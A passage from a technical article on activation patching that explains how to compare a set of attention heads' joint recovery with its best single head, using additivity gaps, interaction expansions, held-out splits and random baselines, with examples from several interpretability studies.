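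L4H11 contributes nothing alone but up to 0.44 logits when combined with certain other heads, so it resembles one input to an AND gate. L9H6 is mostly redundant, and in the worst case it lowers the logit difference by 1.2, which is consistent with its negative noising effect.

L9H9 had the highest PIE of any head, but its gain on its own is close to zero, probably because the two experiments activate the head differently. Denoising inserts L9H9's output from the clean run, which already reflects the effect of the S-inhibition heads. Aghilar and colleagues let L9H9 compute its own output while those heads are ablated, so its input contains little information about which name to copy. A head can therefore have a large PIE even if it does almost nothing without the heads it depends on.

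The split has an advantage over INT, a single signed number in which L9H9's redundancy in some states can cancel its synergy in others. Aghilar and colleagues prove a stronger result for pairwise interaction scores. If an output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on, any two inputs are uninformative without the third. Some standard pairwise scores are then zero, and others assign the three-way effect to pairs that have no effect of their own. The split instead classifies each input as purely synergistic.

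The method's weaknesses are the computation it needs and its dependence on extremes. The number of combinations doubles with every head, so the full 26-head circuit would require testing about 67 million, and larger sets require sampling. The lowest and highest gains each come from a single state out of 512, which the model may never enter in normal use. The split describes a head's possible contributions well, but not how often the head makes them.

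### Reporting the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against trying to eliminate interaction from patching results. Ranking heads by PIE alone would remove it but also discard most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Completely separating the heads' effects would require testing every combination of heads, which is impossible in a large model. They recommend treating INT as a finding, as epidemiologists do. In one study of a stomach infection, alcohol appeared to cause the infection in younger people but protect against it in older ones, and a single average effect would have hidden this difference.

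In the IOI circuit, the signs of PIE and INT roughly separate three kinds of head. Name movers and most of the similar backups have positive PIE and negative INT, because they matter less when the rest of the model is clean. Heads that detect the repeated name have near-zero PIE but positive INT, because they matter only when later heads can use their signal. The negative name movers have negative PIE and positive INT.

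This classification is easier to trust in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already established the heads' roles, than in a model without such labels. INT also doesn't identify which components a head interacts with. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive INT, but without L8H6 the induction heads help less and the negative name movers do less harm. Finding these interactions requires patching several heads together.

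Reporting INT takes little extra work. An experimenter who has already run a denoising sweep has the clean and corrupted scores and needs only a noising sweep to get the last of the four outputs for each head. For GPT-2 small, this raises the total from 146 runs per prompt pair to 290. Readers can use a table of PIE, INT and the total effect for each head to calculate the head's recovery in either direction and see how much it depends on the state of the other heads.

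## How should a circuit's recovery be compared with that of its best head?

To measure what a group of heads does together, an experimenter patches all of them in the same run and computes normalized recovery in the usual way. For a set of heads C, the result is the joint recovery, R(C). A joint recovery of 0.9 is hard to interpret alone, because one head in the set might recover 0.9 by itself. Two subtractions help:

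```
gain over the best head = R(C) − largest R(i) among the heads i in C
additivity gap          = R(C) − Σ R(i) over all heads i in C
```

R(C) measures how much of the behaviour the heads' clean outputs restore together. The gain over the best head shows whether the full set restores more than that head alone. A researcher should check this gain before presenting eight heads as a circuit, because one of them may restore as much. The additivity gap shows whether the heads restore more together than the sum of their separate effects.

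The gain equals the additivity gap plus the single-head recoveries of every head except the best one. If none of those recoveries is negative, a positive additivity gap guarantees a positive gain. The reverse doesn't hold, because the other heads' separate effects can produce a gain even when the additivity gap is zero.

A circuit's gain over its best head also depends on how far that head's recovery falls below 1. In Munigety's sweep, L9H9 alone reached a recovery of 1.02, so a circuit containing it could score higher on those prompts only by overshooting the clean run further. The comparison is more informative when the corruption leaves the best head's recovery well below 1.

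### What a joint patch does

A joint patch applies every replacement during one pass through the corrupted prompt:

```
for each layer:
    every head computes its z from the current residual stream
    for each head in C in this layer:
        replace its z with the value stored from the clean run
    add the outputs of the heads, then of the MLP, to the stream
```

The order matters when one patched head lies upstream of another. Suppose C contains the S-inhibition head L8H6 and the name mover L9H9. When the experimenter patches only L8H6, L9H9 reads the altered stream and computes a new output, which may be closer to its clean value. When the experimenter patches both, L9H9 still computes that output, but the stored clean value then overwrites it. L8H6 can still influence the answer through heads outside C, but no longer through L9H9, so its single-head recovery includes an effect through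 L9H9 that the joint patch blocks.

L9H9's stored value also carries the clean work of all four S-inhibition heads, even if C contains only one of them.

Heads in the same layer don't override one another, because none of them takes another's output as input. The override also applies only at the patched positions, so a head patched only at END still recomputes its output at every other position.

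### Four pairs of heads

| Relation between A and B | R(A) | R(B) | R(A, B) | Gain over the best head | Additivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Mutually dependent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Serial | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The additive heads contribute separately, so patching one doesn't change how much the other adds. The redundant heads supply mostly the same information, so the second adds little once the first is patched. The mutually dependent heads each supply half of what a later component needs, and neither half is much use alone. In the serial pair, A acts only through B. Patching B directly restores the same output that patching A would restore in B, so A adds nothing to the joint patch.

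Three of the four pairs recover more than their best head, but only the mutually dependent pair has a positive additivity gap. Any two heads with separate positive effects will together recover more than the better one alone, and so will two heads that mostly duplicate each other. A pair's higher recovery therefore doesn't show that its heads cooperate.

A gain can come from two heads that never help on the same prompt. Suppose head A recovers 0.8 on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, while head B does the opposite. Each has a mean recovery of 0.4. If patching both heads recovers 0.8 on every prompt, the gain over the best head's mean is 0.4, even though the pair never beats the better head on any prompt. A scatter plot of the two heads' recoveries, with one point per prompt, would show this pattern.

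#### A difference is safer than a ratio

Some comparisons are easier to state as a ratio, such as "the circuit recovers three times as much as its best head". But the ratio is unstable when the best head recovers almost nothing. For the mutually dependent pair, R(C)/R(best) is 0.9/0.05, or 18. If a new sample of prompts lowered the best head's recovery to 0.01, the ratio would rise to 90, and at −0.01 it would be −90. The gain, R(C) − R(best), would rise only from 0.85 to 0.89 in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

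*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studies models whose activations have been rounded to save computation, and restores the full-precision outputs of chosen heads. On a retrieval task in Qwen3-4B, no single head helped, but restoring 30 heads together recovered 0.71 of the gap. Because no single head helped, the ratio of the circuit's recovery to the best head's would be meaningless, but the difference between them, roughly 0.7, is easy to understand.

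This result doesn't show whether the 30 heads depend on one another. Thirty separate effects of 0.024 would also add up to about 0.71, and each could be too small to distinguish from zero. The additivity gap, with an interval for the whole sum of single-head recoveries, would show whether the heads depend on one another or have small, separate effects.

### Expanding joint recovery into interactions

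With two heads, the additivity gap is a single interaction. With more, it combines many. Write R(S) for the recovery from patching a set S, with R = 0 for the empty set. The interaction of a group is what remains of its joint recovery after subtracting the contributions of all its smaller groups:

```
I(i, j)    = R(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)
I(i, j, k) = R(i, j, k) − R(i, j) − R(i, k) − R(j, k)
             + R(i) + R(j) + R(k)

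in general:  I(T) = Σ over subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) R(S)
```

Adding the interactions back up gives the joint recovery:

```
R(C) = Σ R(i) + Σ I(i, j) + Σ I(i, j, k) + ... + I(C)
```

To prove this, we sum I(T) over every subset T of C and collect the terms in each R(S). R(S) appears once for each T that contains S, and its sign alternates with the size of T. If S has m fewer heads than C, these signs sum to (1 − 1)^m, which is zero unless m is zero, so only R(C) remains.

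The proof doesn't depend on any property of transformers. It holds for any set of heads, in any layers and at any positions, even if one head overrides the effect of another. It doesn't explain why an interaction is large, but it shows that the additivity gap is the sum of all interactions among two or more heads. The gap can therefore be zero because a positive interaction in one pair cancels an equal negative one in another. A set of ten heads has 45 interactions between pairs and 968 among three or more heads.

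A pair's interaction also depends on which other heads are active. I(i, j) describes the pair when every other head starts from its corrupted state. Aghilar and colleagues measured the corresponding quantity for pairs of IOI heads in every state of the other eight heads in their set, and recorded its largest positive and negative values. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for the positive extreme and 0.165 for the negative one, so the same two heads can help each other in one state and replace each other in another.

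#### The same circuit in the other direction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding expansion for noising in Theorem 4.1. They start from the clean run and measure how far the score falls, so their single-head terms are noising effects. The algebra is the same, but the interactions can have the opposite sign. The table gives idealised effects for A alone, B alone and both together.

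| Relation between A and B | Denoising effects | Gap | Noising effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output needs both | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Either one is enough | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| A acts only through B | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

A positive gap is thus a sign of mutual dependence under denoising but of backup under noising. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. They concluded from this excess that the two MLPs partly do the same job.

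The table also shows how to tell redundant heads from serial ones, which look alike under denoising. Noising one head alone does damage if the heads are serial, but little if they are redundant. Another check is to patch A while holding B at its corrupted value. A's recovery disappears if A acts only through B, and stays the same if the two work in parallel.

#### Adding a head can lower the recovery

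When a head h joins a set C, the joint recovery changes by R(h) plus every interaction between h and the heads already in C. If that total is negative, the larger set recovers less than C. Suppose a helpful head recovers 0.6, a harmful one recovers −0.3, and the two together recover 0.4. The additivity gap is +0.1 because the harmful head lowers recovery slightly less when the helpful head is clean, but the pair still recovers 0.2 less than the helpful head alone.

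*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) found that, in small pools of heads, adding a head to a set lowered the set's score in 17% to 31% of the measured cases. The paper studied how the balance between two repeated symbols in a prompt affects Pythia-410M's choice between two unrelated answer words. The score combined how much of this effect disappeared after ablation with how closely patching reproduced it. Because the score penalises overshooting, some of the heads that lowered it may have pushed in the right direction but too far.

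The same pattern appears on a larger scale with noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. A low R(C) therefore doesn't prove that a set lacks useful heads. Dropping the harmful heads would raise R(C), but would also leave part of the mechanism out of the description.

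### The score can create apparent cooperation

The additivity gap is meaningful only on a scale where separate effects should add. Logit differences come close to meeting this condition because each logit is roughly a sum of the components' contributions, but probabilities do not.

Suppose the model chooses between two answers, with a logit difference of −4 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one. Patching either of two heads adds 3 to the logit difference, whether or not the other is patched. Patching one head moves it from −4 to −1, and patching both moves it to 2. In logits, the recoveries are 3/8 = 0.375 for each head and 6/8 = 0.75 for the pair, so the additivity gap is zero.

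In probability, the corrupted run gives the right answer 1.8% and the clean run 98.2%. One head raises this to 26.9%, and both raise it to 88.1%:

```
one head:    (0.269 − 0.018) / (0.982 − 0.018) = 0.26
both heads:  (0.881 − 0.018) / (0.982 − 0.018) = 0.895
gap:         0.895 − 0.26 − 0.26               = 0.37
```

The heads now seem to cooperate strongly, although nothing about them has changed. Different effect sizes produce different illusions:

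| Each head adds | One head, both heads (logits) | One head, both heads (probability) | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.895 | +0.37 |
| 4 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.625, 1.25 | 0.74, 1.02 | −0.46 |

All three pairs are exactly additive in logits. In probability, the heads that add 5 look redundant, because either one alone brings the probability close to its ceiling.

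Counting flipped answers is even more extreme. In the case where each head adds 3, patching one head leaves the logit difference at −1 and the answer wrong, while patching both raises it to 2 and makes the answer right. Recovery is 0 for each head and 1 for the pair, which looks as if the heads depend entirely on each other. *Many Biases, One Circuit* measures recovery this way, which suits its question of how many wrong answers a set of heads can undo. However, comparing a set's score with the sum of its heads' scores would not show whether the heads interact.

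Even when recovery is measured in logits, the model's final normalisation can produce a small gap. A researcher who finds a gap of a few hundredths should check whether it remains when the normalisation factor is held fixed.

### Making the comparison fair

The joint patch and the single-head patches should use the same prompt pairs, filter and denominator. Each head should also be patched at the same positions in both. If an experimenter scores a head alone at END but patches it at every position as part of the set, the set's gain over its best head includes the effect of the extra positions.

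The averaging rule must also be the same for the circuit and the head, and it should be a mean. The expansion holds on each prompt, so it also holds for means of ratios and for ratios of means. It fails for medians, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

#### Choosing heads on one split and scoring them on another

The top-ranked head's recovery tends to be too high on the prompts used for the ranking, because the head ranked first partly by chance. The same bias affects any set of heads chosen from the top of the ranking.

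Suppose, as an extreme example of this bias, that all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have a true mean recovery of zero, that each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02, and that the effects add. The top head would score about 0.05 by chance. Patching the top eight together on the same prompts would recover about 0.32, a gain of 0.27 over the best head, but the expected recovery on new prompts would be zero. The bias is rarely this large in real sweeps, because most useless heads barely affect the score on any prompt, but it still favours the set over the single head.

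The remedy is to use one set of prompts to rank the heads, choose C and its size, and identify the best head, and then compute every reported figure on a second set. If a researcher tries ten sizes of C on the second set and reports the best one, that set has become part of the selection, and the final figure needs to be computed on a third set.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* reports that a set of seven heads in Gemma-2-2b reversed 89% of the changed answers in the items used for selection and 80% in held-out items. In its tests on other models, some held-out items shared a question with a selection item and differed only in the misleading cue. The paper also includes a stricter test, in which heads were chosen using three types of cue and scored on the fourth.

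Separate batches don't help if they contain the same prompts. Li and colleagues used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but in three of their four experimental conditions, the rules for arranging the symbols allowed only one prompt for each count. They acknowledge this and report no prompt-sampling intervals for those conditions. Template-based tasks such as IOI have a milder form of this problem, so splitting by template or by name is safer than splitting at random.

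A single split can also give a good result by chance. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which chose the best of many places to patch a model, repeated its split validation 200 times. The spread across splits shows how much the result depends on which prompts fall in each part.

#### Putting an interval on the difference

Some prompts give high recovery for many patches at once, so R(C) and R(best) can be correlated across samples. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and each has a standard error of 0.03. The standard error of their difference is then 0.013, and a gain of 0.05 is clear. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.042 and make the same gain look doubtful. Overlapping confidence intervals for R(C) and R(best) therefore don't show that the gain is zero.

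A paired bootstrap keeps this information:

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw n held-out prompt pairs with replacement
    G    = sum of the gaps
    R_C  = (sum of changes from patching C) / G
    R_i  = (sum of changes from patching head i) / G     for each head in C
    record R_C − R_i for each head, and R_C − Σ R_i
report the 95% interval for each recorded difference
```

Comparing C with each of its heads removes the need to assume that the first split picked the true best one. If all the intervals for R_C − R_i lie above zero, C has higher recovery than each of its heads.

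Aghilar and colleagues apply the same principle to pair interactions. They evaluate the four scores used to calculate each interaction on the same random samples, so that much of the shared noise cancels in the subtraction.

An interval for a fixed set of heads does not include the uncertainty about which heads belong in the set. To include it, a researcher could rerun the selection on resampled prompts from the first split, as Méloux and colleagues did in their circuit searches, and score each resulting set on the second split.

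#### Comparison sets of the same size

A set of eight heads might recover something merely because of its size, or because its heads sit in late layers, where outputs reach the logits almost directly. Random sets of the same size control for the number of heads, and depth-matched sets also control for their location. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives its depth-matched sets the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit, with no overlap. It also intervenes on all the heads in those layers as an upper bound.

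One random set of heads is not enough for a baseline. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 heads in a model that processes images and text. They forced the heads to attend either to the part of an image that held the right answer or to a wrong part, and compared the resulting probabilities of the right answer. Depth-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The 12 sets chosen by published methods scored between −0.30 and +0.17, so any of them could have looked better or worse than random, depending on which random set was drawn. The experiment used steering rather than activation patching, but the effects of joint patches could vary as widely across random sets.

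With many random sets, a rank gives a simple p-value:

```
p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

N = number of random sets
b = number of random sets that score at least as high as C
```

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which would exceed 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and drew 250 random sets for the two most promising. This lowered the minimum p-value to 0.004, or 0.048 after correction for the 12 tests.

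Random heads matched to the selected ones in number and depth may still be too weak a control. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), zeroing 24 selected heads in Mistral-7B shifted the logit difference by 0.45, compared with 0.01 for random heads matched only in number. Random heads whose output matrices had the same norm, and which could therefore write equally large vectors, shifted it by 0.31. Most of the selected heads' apparent advantage therefore came from the larger norms of their output matrices. In Gemma-2-2B the advantage remained after norm matching, with shifts of 3.91 for the selected heads and 0.61 for the random ones.

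None of these sets isolates the contribution of the heads in C other than the best one. If one head in C recovers 0.7, C will easily recover more than any random set that lacks it. A sharper control keeps the best head and replaces the other seven with random heads from the same layers. If that set recovers nearly as much as C, the choice of the other seven mattered little.

The source of the activations also needs a control. Wessel patched the circuit's heads again, at the same positions, with values from a prompt that followed the same rule but used different tokens. Any remaining recovery had to come from information that did not depend on the particular tokens.

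#### Recovery curves and the choice of search

Using a single set size can favor either the circuit or its best head, so it is better to plot R(C) for sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more heads. The curve starts at the best head's recovery, and its height above that point is the gain at each size. It flattens when further heads are redundant and falls when they are harmful. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging circuits by this trade-off between recovery and size, and consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than 90% with 10%. The MIB benchmark, which Zhang and Wang use to compare circuits of connections, summarizes such a curve by the area under it.

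Heads are super-additive only if their joint recovery exceeds the sum of their individual recoveries. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes its heads as super-additive because the top eight together recovered more than 100%, which shows only that they exceeded the clean score. Eight additive heads that each recover 15% would together recover 120%, so a recovery above 100% is not evidence of cooperation.

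The curve also depends on how the experimenter picks the heads. The top-k method takes the heads with the largest single-head recoveries. Greedy search starts with the best head and repeatedly adds whichever head raises the joint recovery most. Suppose that five heads have these recoveries:

```
A = 0.50    B = 0.45    D = 0.20    E = 0.05    F = 0.05

A and B = 0.52      redundant
A and D = 0.70      additive
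E and F = 0.90      mutually dependent
all other pairs are additive
```

When choosing two heads, the top-k method selects A and B, which recover 0.52. Greedy search selects A and D, which recover 0.70, because B adds almost nothing once A is present. Neither method selects E and F, because each recovers little on its own and greedy search would have to add one before testing them together. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would find them, but it would take 10,296 patched runs per prompt pair.

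*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses a greedy search that suppresses heads instead of restoring them. At each step it adds the head whose suppression does the most further damage, so it can identify a backup head that looks unimportant while the main head still works.

Li and colleagues compared a greedy search with a ranking by single-head recovery, using sets of equal size. Their score added the removal and recovery measures, so a perfect set would score 2. Greedy search scored 0.13 to 0.17 higher in the three conditions that needed more than one head. Part of this advantage arose because the search optimised both measures, while the ranking used recovery in only one direction. In pools of eight heads, where they could test every subset, the greedy choice came within 0.043 of the best combined score, averaged over the two measures. This suggests that greedy search works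 well in small pools, but these pools contained only heads that had passed earlier screening, which might have excluded a pair like E and F.

Greedy search takes more computation than ranking and is more likely to overfit. Choosing eight heads from 144 takes 1,124 patched runs per prompt pair, compared with 144 for a ranking, and each extra comparison is another chance to pick a head that scored well by luck. Vig and colleagues ran both methods on attention heads in 2020. Plotting the two curves together on held-out prompts shows whether the search found heads that complement one another or only fitted its sample more closely.

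## What have experiments found when heads are patched together?

Joint patching of attention heads goes back to Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2 models. They chose sets of heads by top-k ranking and by greedy search, and found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. They described the effects as synergistic because components could strengthen or weaken one another.

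Some of that synergy may come from the score, which was the probability of an anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of a stereotypical one. Adding to the logit difference multiplies this ratio. If patching either of two heads doubles the ratio, and their effects add exactly in logits, patching both quadruples it. Each head alone then raises the ratio by 100%, while the pair raises it by 300%, which exceeds the 200% sum even though the heads don't interact.

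In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching several layers together with the sum of their separate effects, though they patched MLPs rather than heads. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". After adding noise to the landmark's tokens, they restored MLP outputs at its last token, either one layer at a time or in windows of adjacent layers. Measured in probability, the highest joint effect for windows of three layers was 1.40 times the highest sum of single-layer effects over a window of the same size. The ratio was 1.75 for windows of five layers and 1.59 for windows of ten.

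Measuring effects in probability can make a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects even when they add in logits, but this is probably not the whole explanation here. Across the window sizes, scores and corruption methods they tested, Zhang and Nanda typically found that the peak from joint patching was at least 20% higher than the peak from summing single-layer effects. They suggest two causes. First, when only one layer is patched, the next few MLPs still compute from partly corrupted input and can write wrong information back into the residual stream, whereas a joint patch overwrites their outputs too. Second, several layers together may give the right answer a large boost that no single layer can. They advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

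### Exceeding the sum of the single effects

*In-Context Fixation* studies a failure in which the examples in a prompt override the question. Each prompt contains eight labelled descriptions of animals, followed by an unlabelled description of a dog. With a balanced mix of "dog" and "cat" labels, Pythia-1B gives "dog" an average probability of 0.443. When all eight labels are "cat", the probability falls to 0.048.

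The study patched the outputs of all 128 heads, one at a time, from the balanced prompt into the all-cat prompt. It then patched together the heads with the highest individual recoveries. L10H5 had the highest recovery, at 16.7%, so the individual recoveries of the heads patched together can add up to at most 16.7% times the number of heads in that group.

| Heads patched | Joint recovery | Highest possible sum |
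|---|---|---|
| L10H5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Also L8H0 | 39.1% | 33.4% |
| Also L7H2 and L10H4 | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| Also L12H0, L14H2, L13H2 and L8H2 | 129.8% | 133.6% |

The pair's score is at least 5.7 percentage points higher than any possible sum of its heads' individual scores, and the score for the set of four is at least 20.8 points higher. Both sets are therefore super-additive on this score. The paper calls the set of eight super-additive, but its score is below 133.6%, the largest possible sum for that set.

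Even so, the eight heads patched together probably do recover more than the sum of their individual recoveries. For the individual recoveries to add up to 129.8%, the seven heads other than the best would have to average 16.2% each, almost as much as the best head. Five of the eight heads are in layers where patching the entire attention output recovered less than 11%. A head that lowers recovery could offset a stronger head in the same layer, but this is unlikely to have happened in every case.

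#### How much the probability score explains

The surplus may still be unrelated to cooperation, because the study measured recovery in probability. A rough check is to convert the averages to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "dog". If the model is choosing between two labels, the log-odds equal the logit difference.

```
all-cat prompt:     p = 0.048     log-odds = −2.99
L10H5 patched:      p = 0.114     log-odds = −2.05     increase = 0.94

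two heads, each adding 0.94:      p = 0.247     recovery = 50%
four heads, each adding 0.94:     p = 0.681     recovery = 160%
```

Two heads as strong as L10H5 would thus recover 50% without interacting, and four would recover 160%. The observed values of 39.1% and 87.6% are lower. Four non-interacting heads would reach 87.6% if the three weaker ones each recovered about 8% alone, and eight would reach 129.8% if the seven weaker ones each recovered about 4%. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats every prompt as if it had the average probability, but they show that the published recoveries are compatible with heads whose effects simply add. Repeating the joint patches with the logit difference would settle whether the heads interact.

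The same paper's results for whole attention layers also look different in log-odds than in probability. Patched separately, layers 7, 10 and 11 recovered 47.8%, 25.9% and 42.4%, a total of 116.1%. Patched together, they recovered 98.4% in the main experiment, with a 95% interval of 84% to 112% over 400 combinations of test item and example order, and 113.5% in a separate search over all sets of three layers. The layers therefore look roughly additive in probability. In log-odds, their separate effects would add up to a recovery of about 200%, so the joint result would look strongly sub-additive. Some overlap is plausible because part of layer 7's effect can pass through layers 10 and 11, whose outputs the joint patch overwrites.

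*In-Context Fixation* also tested Llama-3.2-1B, where the best single layer recovered 6.7%. Patching five layers together recovered 89.2%, although their separate effects could add up to at most 33.5%. The paper reports that patching all 16 layers recovered 100%. That result is mainly a check on the code, because the final token is the same in both prompts and replacing every attention output at that position with its clean value removes all the corruption there.

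The layer experiments have better controls than the head experiments. Among all 560 sets of three layers in Pythia-1B, the chosen set had the second-highest recovery, and the average was 18.0%. The chosen set's recovery averaged 102.9% across four groups of example orderings. These were new orders of the same eight examples, so the test provides little evidence about new examples. The paper reports no random-head comparison or held-out result for the sets of heads.

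#### A surplus in logits

A small informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat found a larger surplus using the logit difference. The clean prompt names four fruits and then counts off three of them, so the model should name the missing one, "Mango". The corrupted prompt counts off "Mango" instead of "Orange", which makes "Orange" the missing fruit. The logit difference between the two answers was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

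Patching heads 4 and 9 of layer 12 recovered 17.2% each when patched alone and 74.8% when patched together. The joint recovery is 57.6 percentage points higher than that of either head alone and 40.4 points higher than the sum of the two (the additivity gap). Patching all 16 heads of the layer recovered 79.9%, only about five points more than the pair.

The write-up suggests that one head's output may become input for the other, but two heads in the same layer cannot pass information to each other within a single pass. The surplus must therefore arise in later components that respond differently to both outputs together than to either one alone. Because both prompts are ordinary examples of the task, inserting "Mango" activations into the "Orange" prompt is also a noising experiment on the "Orange" prompt. Read this way, either head's original output was enough to preserve most of the preference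 for "Orange", as with backup heads. The experiment used one pair of prompts, so even a surplus this large may not hold for other fruits or wording.

### Held-out questions and random sets

*Many Biases, One Circuit* has a larger sample and tests its heads mostly on new cases. It gives chat models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." Recovery is again the share of changed answers, or flips, that the patch reverses. The patch applies only at the last prompt token.

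The study ranked heads in a band of middle layers, covering about 40% of most models' depth, by the flips each head reversed. It then patched the top eight or 16 heads together on other flips, pooling four types of cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong label.

| Model | Top 8 heads | Top 16 heads |
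|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

In Llama, the effect is concentrated in a few heads, and doubling the number of heads adds only two percentage points. The effect is spread across more heads in Gemma-2-9B and especially in Qwen-2.5-14B, where patching 16 heads still leaves over 40% of the flips in place. Size alone is probably not the reason, since the study has only one model this large and ranked that model's heads on two cue types instead of four.

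For Llama, two of every ten test flips were also used to select the heads. This overlap could not have inflated the result by much, because even if the patch reversed all of those flips, it must have reversed about 90% of the rest to reach 92% overall.

#### Weak random sets, with one exception

Random sets of eight heads reversed 2% to 5% of flips on average, and the highest average from any series of draws was 8%. For sets of 16 heads, the highest average was 11%. The study drew a new random set for every flip, so these averages do not show how well the best single set would do. In Gemma-2-2b, it kept 30 random sets of seven heads fixed across a group of flips. Their mean recovery was 4%, and the best set reached 29%. The selected seven heads reversed 89% of the same flips.

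Selecting heads on some cue types and testing them on another reduces the chance that the result is specific to one kind of prompt. In Llama, patching eight heads selected on three cue types reversed 81% to 98% of the flips caused by the fourth. In Gemma-2-9B, it reversed 60% to 75%. Random sets of heads averaged 1% to 6% in both models. Each figure comes from only 32 to 40 flips, but the direction is consistent, and Llama's top two heads were the same whichever cue type the study left out.

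#### The missing comparison with the best head

Outperforming random heads by a wide margin does not show how much a set of heads improves on its best single member. The study reports a single-head result for OLMo-2-7B, where patching head L18H19 alone reversed 63% of flips after supervised fine-tuning and 53% in the final model. Patching Llama's eight heads together gave 92% recovery. If one of them were as strong as L18H19, patching all eight would add 30 to 40 percentage points to what that head recovered alone.

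The gains from patching groups of heads together are sometimes very small. The study calls heads "readers" if their strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the cued option, and "writers" if they reverse many flips but mostly attend elsewhere. In one experiment, placing either eight chat turns or three example questions before the prompt made the untuned Llama-3.1-8B model follow cues.

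| Heads patched | After eight chat turns | After three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 2% | 3% |
| Three writers | 48% | 54% |
| All six | 53% | 60% |

Patching the six heads together recovered only five or six percentage points more than patching the writer heads alone. Random sets of six heads recovered at most 7%. The two samples contained 122 and 186 flips.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2b suggests why readers and writers overlap. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but the same patch reversed only 1 flip when three writers were held at their outputs from the cued prompt. The readers therefore acted almost entirely through the writers. However, three random heads from the same layers also worked mostly through the writers, reversing 10 flips normally and 3 with the writers held fixed. The result does not establish a special connection between readers and writers,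 because the writers pass on the effects of many heads.

Patching more heads can reduce recovery. When Llama answered open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, patching the full set of circuit heads reversed 4 of 56 flips, while patching only the circuit's writer heads reversed 10. Random sets of the full set's size reversed at most 3. In Gemma-2-2b, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of 154 flips, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. The heads that account for most flips on multiple-choice questions therefore play at most a modest role when the model writes its own answer.

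### Many heads with little effect alone

In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, the clean and corrupted runs use the same text, and the only difference is that the model's activations are rounded to four bits in the corrupted run. Recovery is the share of the resulting drop in the correct token's log probability that the patch reverses.

The study used two tasks made from random tokens. Retrieval asks the model to recall which value went with a given key among 16 pairs. Induction asks it to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The study ranked heads with attribution patching on 500 calibration prompts, then measured the effects with real patches on 500 new ones. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, with 95% intervals in brackets:

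| Heads restored | Retrieval | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.46) | 0.41 (0.34 to 0.48) |
| Top 30 | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.84) | 0.56 (0.50 to 0.61) |
| Top 100 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.73) |

Restoring ten heads together helps induction more than retrieval, but adding the next 20 helps retrieval much more than induction. The study found a similar contrast when it restored each task's top 12 heads one at a time. It counted a head as helpful if its 95% interval lay entirely above zero.

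| Model | Helpful alone, retrieval | Helpful alone, induction | Top 30 together, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 0.59 |

The finding that no tested head helps retrieval alone therefore applies to only one of the three models, Qwen3-4B. Even there, the interval for ten heads together is 0.36 wide, so small effects from individual heads could easily go undetected.

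#### Possible reasons for the collective effect

The study also used path patching to send one head's restored output to a single destination. In Qwen3-4B, six of the 12 retrieval heads helped when their restored output went directly to the logits, but none helped when all later components could respond to it. Sending a head's restored output to one later head did not help on the retrieval task in any of the three models, and sometimes made the answer worse.

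These results may arise because a restored head improves the logits directly, but later heads that still work with rounded activations respond to the change in a way that cancels the improvement. Restoring 30 heads together overwrites many of those responses. This explanation resembles Zhang and Nanda's suggestion that a joint patch blocks corrupted information within the patched layers. It would require only that the heads stop cancelling one another's improvements, not that they perform a shared computation.

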